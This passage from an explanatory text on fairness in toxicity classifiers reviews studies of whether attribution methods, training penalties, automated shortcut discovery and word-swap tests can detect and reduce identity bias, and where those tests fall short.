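A single attribution score can miss these differences. SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same average score for the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, although one flagged 78 per cent of harmless mentions and the other 22 per cent. LIME gave the word an average score of about zero for the Davidson hate classifier, which also flagged 78 per cent of harmless mentions. Six classifiers and two groups are fairly limited evidence that the pattern holds generally, but the errors it predicts are large.

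### Can attributions find unfair predictions?

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison. They tested 16 variants of attribution methods on BERT, RoBERTa and three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using online comments that mentioned race, gender or religion. They left out comments with slurs, which are reasonable evidence of toxicity.

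For each comment, they took the identity word with the largest attribution, ignoring its sign, as a measure of how much the classifier relied on identity. They compared this with the effect of a swap:

unfairness(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups|

Here f is the probability the classifier gives to the label it predicted for the original comment. If attributions can identify unfair predictions, the two measures should be correlated. The table gives the correlations for comments about race. The last column comes from a small test with people.

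| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B | People's ratings of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Gradient norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Gradient × input, size only | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gradient × input, averaged | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

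Leave-one-out was the best method for BERT and close to the best for Qwen. This result is partly inevitable because leave-one-out changes the same word as the swap and compares the same output. In the invented classifier, the two measures are identical for "gay" and "straight". The lower correlations for Qwen show that they can differ in a real model.

If a list of word pairs already exists, swapping the words and measuring the unfairness directly is simpler. Leave-one-out is more useful when an identity word has no obvious counterpart. It also worked almost as well when the researchers scored only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words per gender.

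Scoring every word took 0.33 seconds per comment for BERT and 4.2 seconds for Qwen, about 13 and 18 times as long as computing a gradient. But a fairness check only needs to erase the identity words, which takes one extra model run per word.

Annotators read 48 comments with their attributions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Absolute leave-one-out scores helped them most. Four of the six annotators said explanations without signs made bias easier to spot, perhaps because they did not have to work out whether a word counted for or against the label.

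Wang and colleagues found no clear link between a method's faithfulness scores and its ability to detect bias. DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the network's layers, had the highest comprehensiveness for BERT, at 16.1 points, but a correlation of only 0.40. Absolute leave-one-out scores had a comprehensiveness of just 0.8. Comprehensiveness depends on the ranking of all the words, while a fairness check depends on accurate scores for only one or two.

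Asking a language model whether it had been biased worked much worse. Qwen3-4B reported bias in 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those were fairer on average than the rest. A model with 120 billion parameters was better at identifying unfair predictions, but a simple rule based on the gradient norm beat both. The half of the predictions that the rule flagged had an average unfairness of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the other half.

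### Choosing and training fairer classifiers

The same study tested whether attributions can help a developer choose the fairest of several classifiers. The candidates were ordinary models and versions treated to reduce bias. For each one, the researchers averaged the attributions of identity words on a validation set. They then checked whether ranking the classifiers by this average matched their ranking by unfairness on new comments.

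No attribution method reliably ranked the candidate models by fairness. Leave-one-out gave a high correlation for gender and religion with Qwen, but not in every setting. Measuring unfairness by swaps on the validation set was consistently better, and for the language models it ranked the candidates in exactly the right order. It also often takes less computation, so there is little reason to choose a model by its attributions. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing a model changes its attributions, which makes scores hard to compare between models.

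Attributions were more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on identity words:

loss = usual loss + α · average attribution of the identity words

For leave-one-out, they simplified the penalty to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with all identity words masked. This resembles logit pairing, except that identity words are masked instead of swapped. This penalty needed small values of α, between 0.002 and 0.01, while the other methods used values from 0.01 to 100.

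The penalties consistently reduced the difference between groups in the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed, across all the methods and usually with little loss of accuracy. Other measures did not always improve. A penalty based on integrated gradients reduced the difference in missed toxic comments about Black and white people from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy by one point. But the difference in false positives rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when the researchers chose the penalty's strength with that measure in mind.

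Penalising attributions might also hide a classifier's bias by lowering the scores of identity words while the classifier still treats groups differently. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the detection test on the retrained BERT models. Leave-one-out and the gradient norm remained about as informative as before, while attention weights became much less so, especially after training that had penalised attention. Auditors should therefore avoid checking a model with the attribution method its developers penalised in training, particularly if that method is attention.

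### Testing a suspected shortcut with edits

All these tests start with a list of suspicious words. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, try to find such words automatically, then use edits to check whether the classifier relies on them.

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
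2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. Another language model rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a third model checks the meaning.
4. If the rewrites significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

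The third and fourth steps matter because a classifier may not use a pattern that exists in the data. When they tested sentence-pair classifiers, one pattern, with a word such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second, was strongly associated with contradiction, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. Of the ten patterns tested, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six.

On a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the system found ten patterns, and the edits confirmed all ten for both networks. Six contained identity words, which covered all of the dataset's eight labelled groups except "male" and "female". The system also listed derogatory language as a shortcut, which is odd because derogatory language is a large part of what a toxicity classifier should detect.

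Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to build balanced groups of comments and retrained the last layer of each network on them. Accuracy on the worst group, the combination of identity and label on which the classifier was least accurate, rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent for RoBERTa. An earlier study that used identity labels assigned by people had reached 70.1 per cent.

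The control task was film-review sentiment, where words like "great" are legitimate evidence. The edits confirmed none of the 13 testable patterns. This is reassuring, but it may partly reflect the requirement that edits keep the correct label. Changing "great" to "wonderful", for example, keeps the label, and any reasonable sentiment classifier will give the same answer.

An edit that removes one pattern can change other things, and the system often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label.

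### Signals that a word swap misses

A classifier can pass every swap test and still treat groups unequally, because names, dialect and topic also carry information about a group. Garg and colleagues make this point about blindness, which hides identity terms but leaves everything associated with them.

Suppose the invented classifier gave "gay" no weight but added 1.5 points for "his husband". Swapping "gay" and "straight" would never change its output, but "My neighbour and his husband are kind" would score 0.378, while the same sentence with "his wife" would score 0.119. Adding this pair to the list of swaps would reveal the difference, but no list can include every name, neighbourhood or hobby associated with a group.

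Bias against a dialect is even harder to test for. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hate-speech classifiers are biased against African American English. Such a bias may depend on small features of grammar and spelling throughout a post, so erasing or swapping one word might have almost no effect. Rewriting the whole post in another dialect would test the bias more directly, but if the rewrite also changed the tone, nobody could tell which change had moved the score. UNMASK doesn't solve this problem either, because it misses any style or topic that can't be described in a line of code.

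Another check compares error rates on real comments about different groups. It can disagree with a swap test in either direction. If "gay" appeared only in comments about marriage and "straight" only in comments about sport, a classifier could be right about all of them and still fail every swap. Another classifier could pass every swap but be right only about the comments on sport.

The same conflict occurs in real classifiers. Wang and colleagues added swapped copies of comments to BERT's training data, which cut its average unfairness on race from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the gap in error rates between comments about Black people and comments about white people grew, from 10.0 to 18.5 points for toxic comments missed and from 0.5 to 5.9 points for false positives. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) finds that image classifiers can also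 pass a counterfactual test and still have unequal error rates.

Comparing error rates requires fair labels and knowing which group each comment concerns. If the people who labelled the comments judged one dialect more harshly, a classifier that copied their judgments would appear to make no errors. Most of these tests also concern the people a text mentions, who may not have written it. A filter could treat posts about gay neighbours fairly and still block gay users more often for the way they write to each other.
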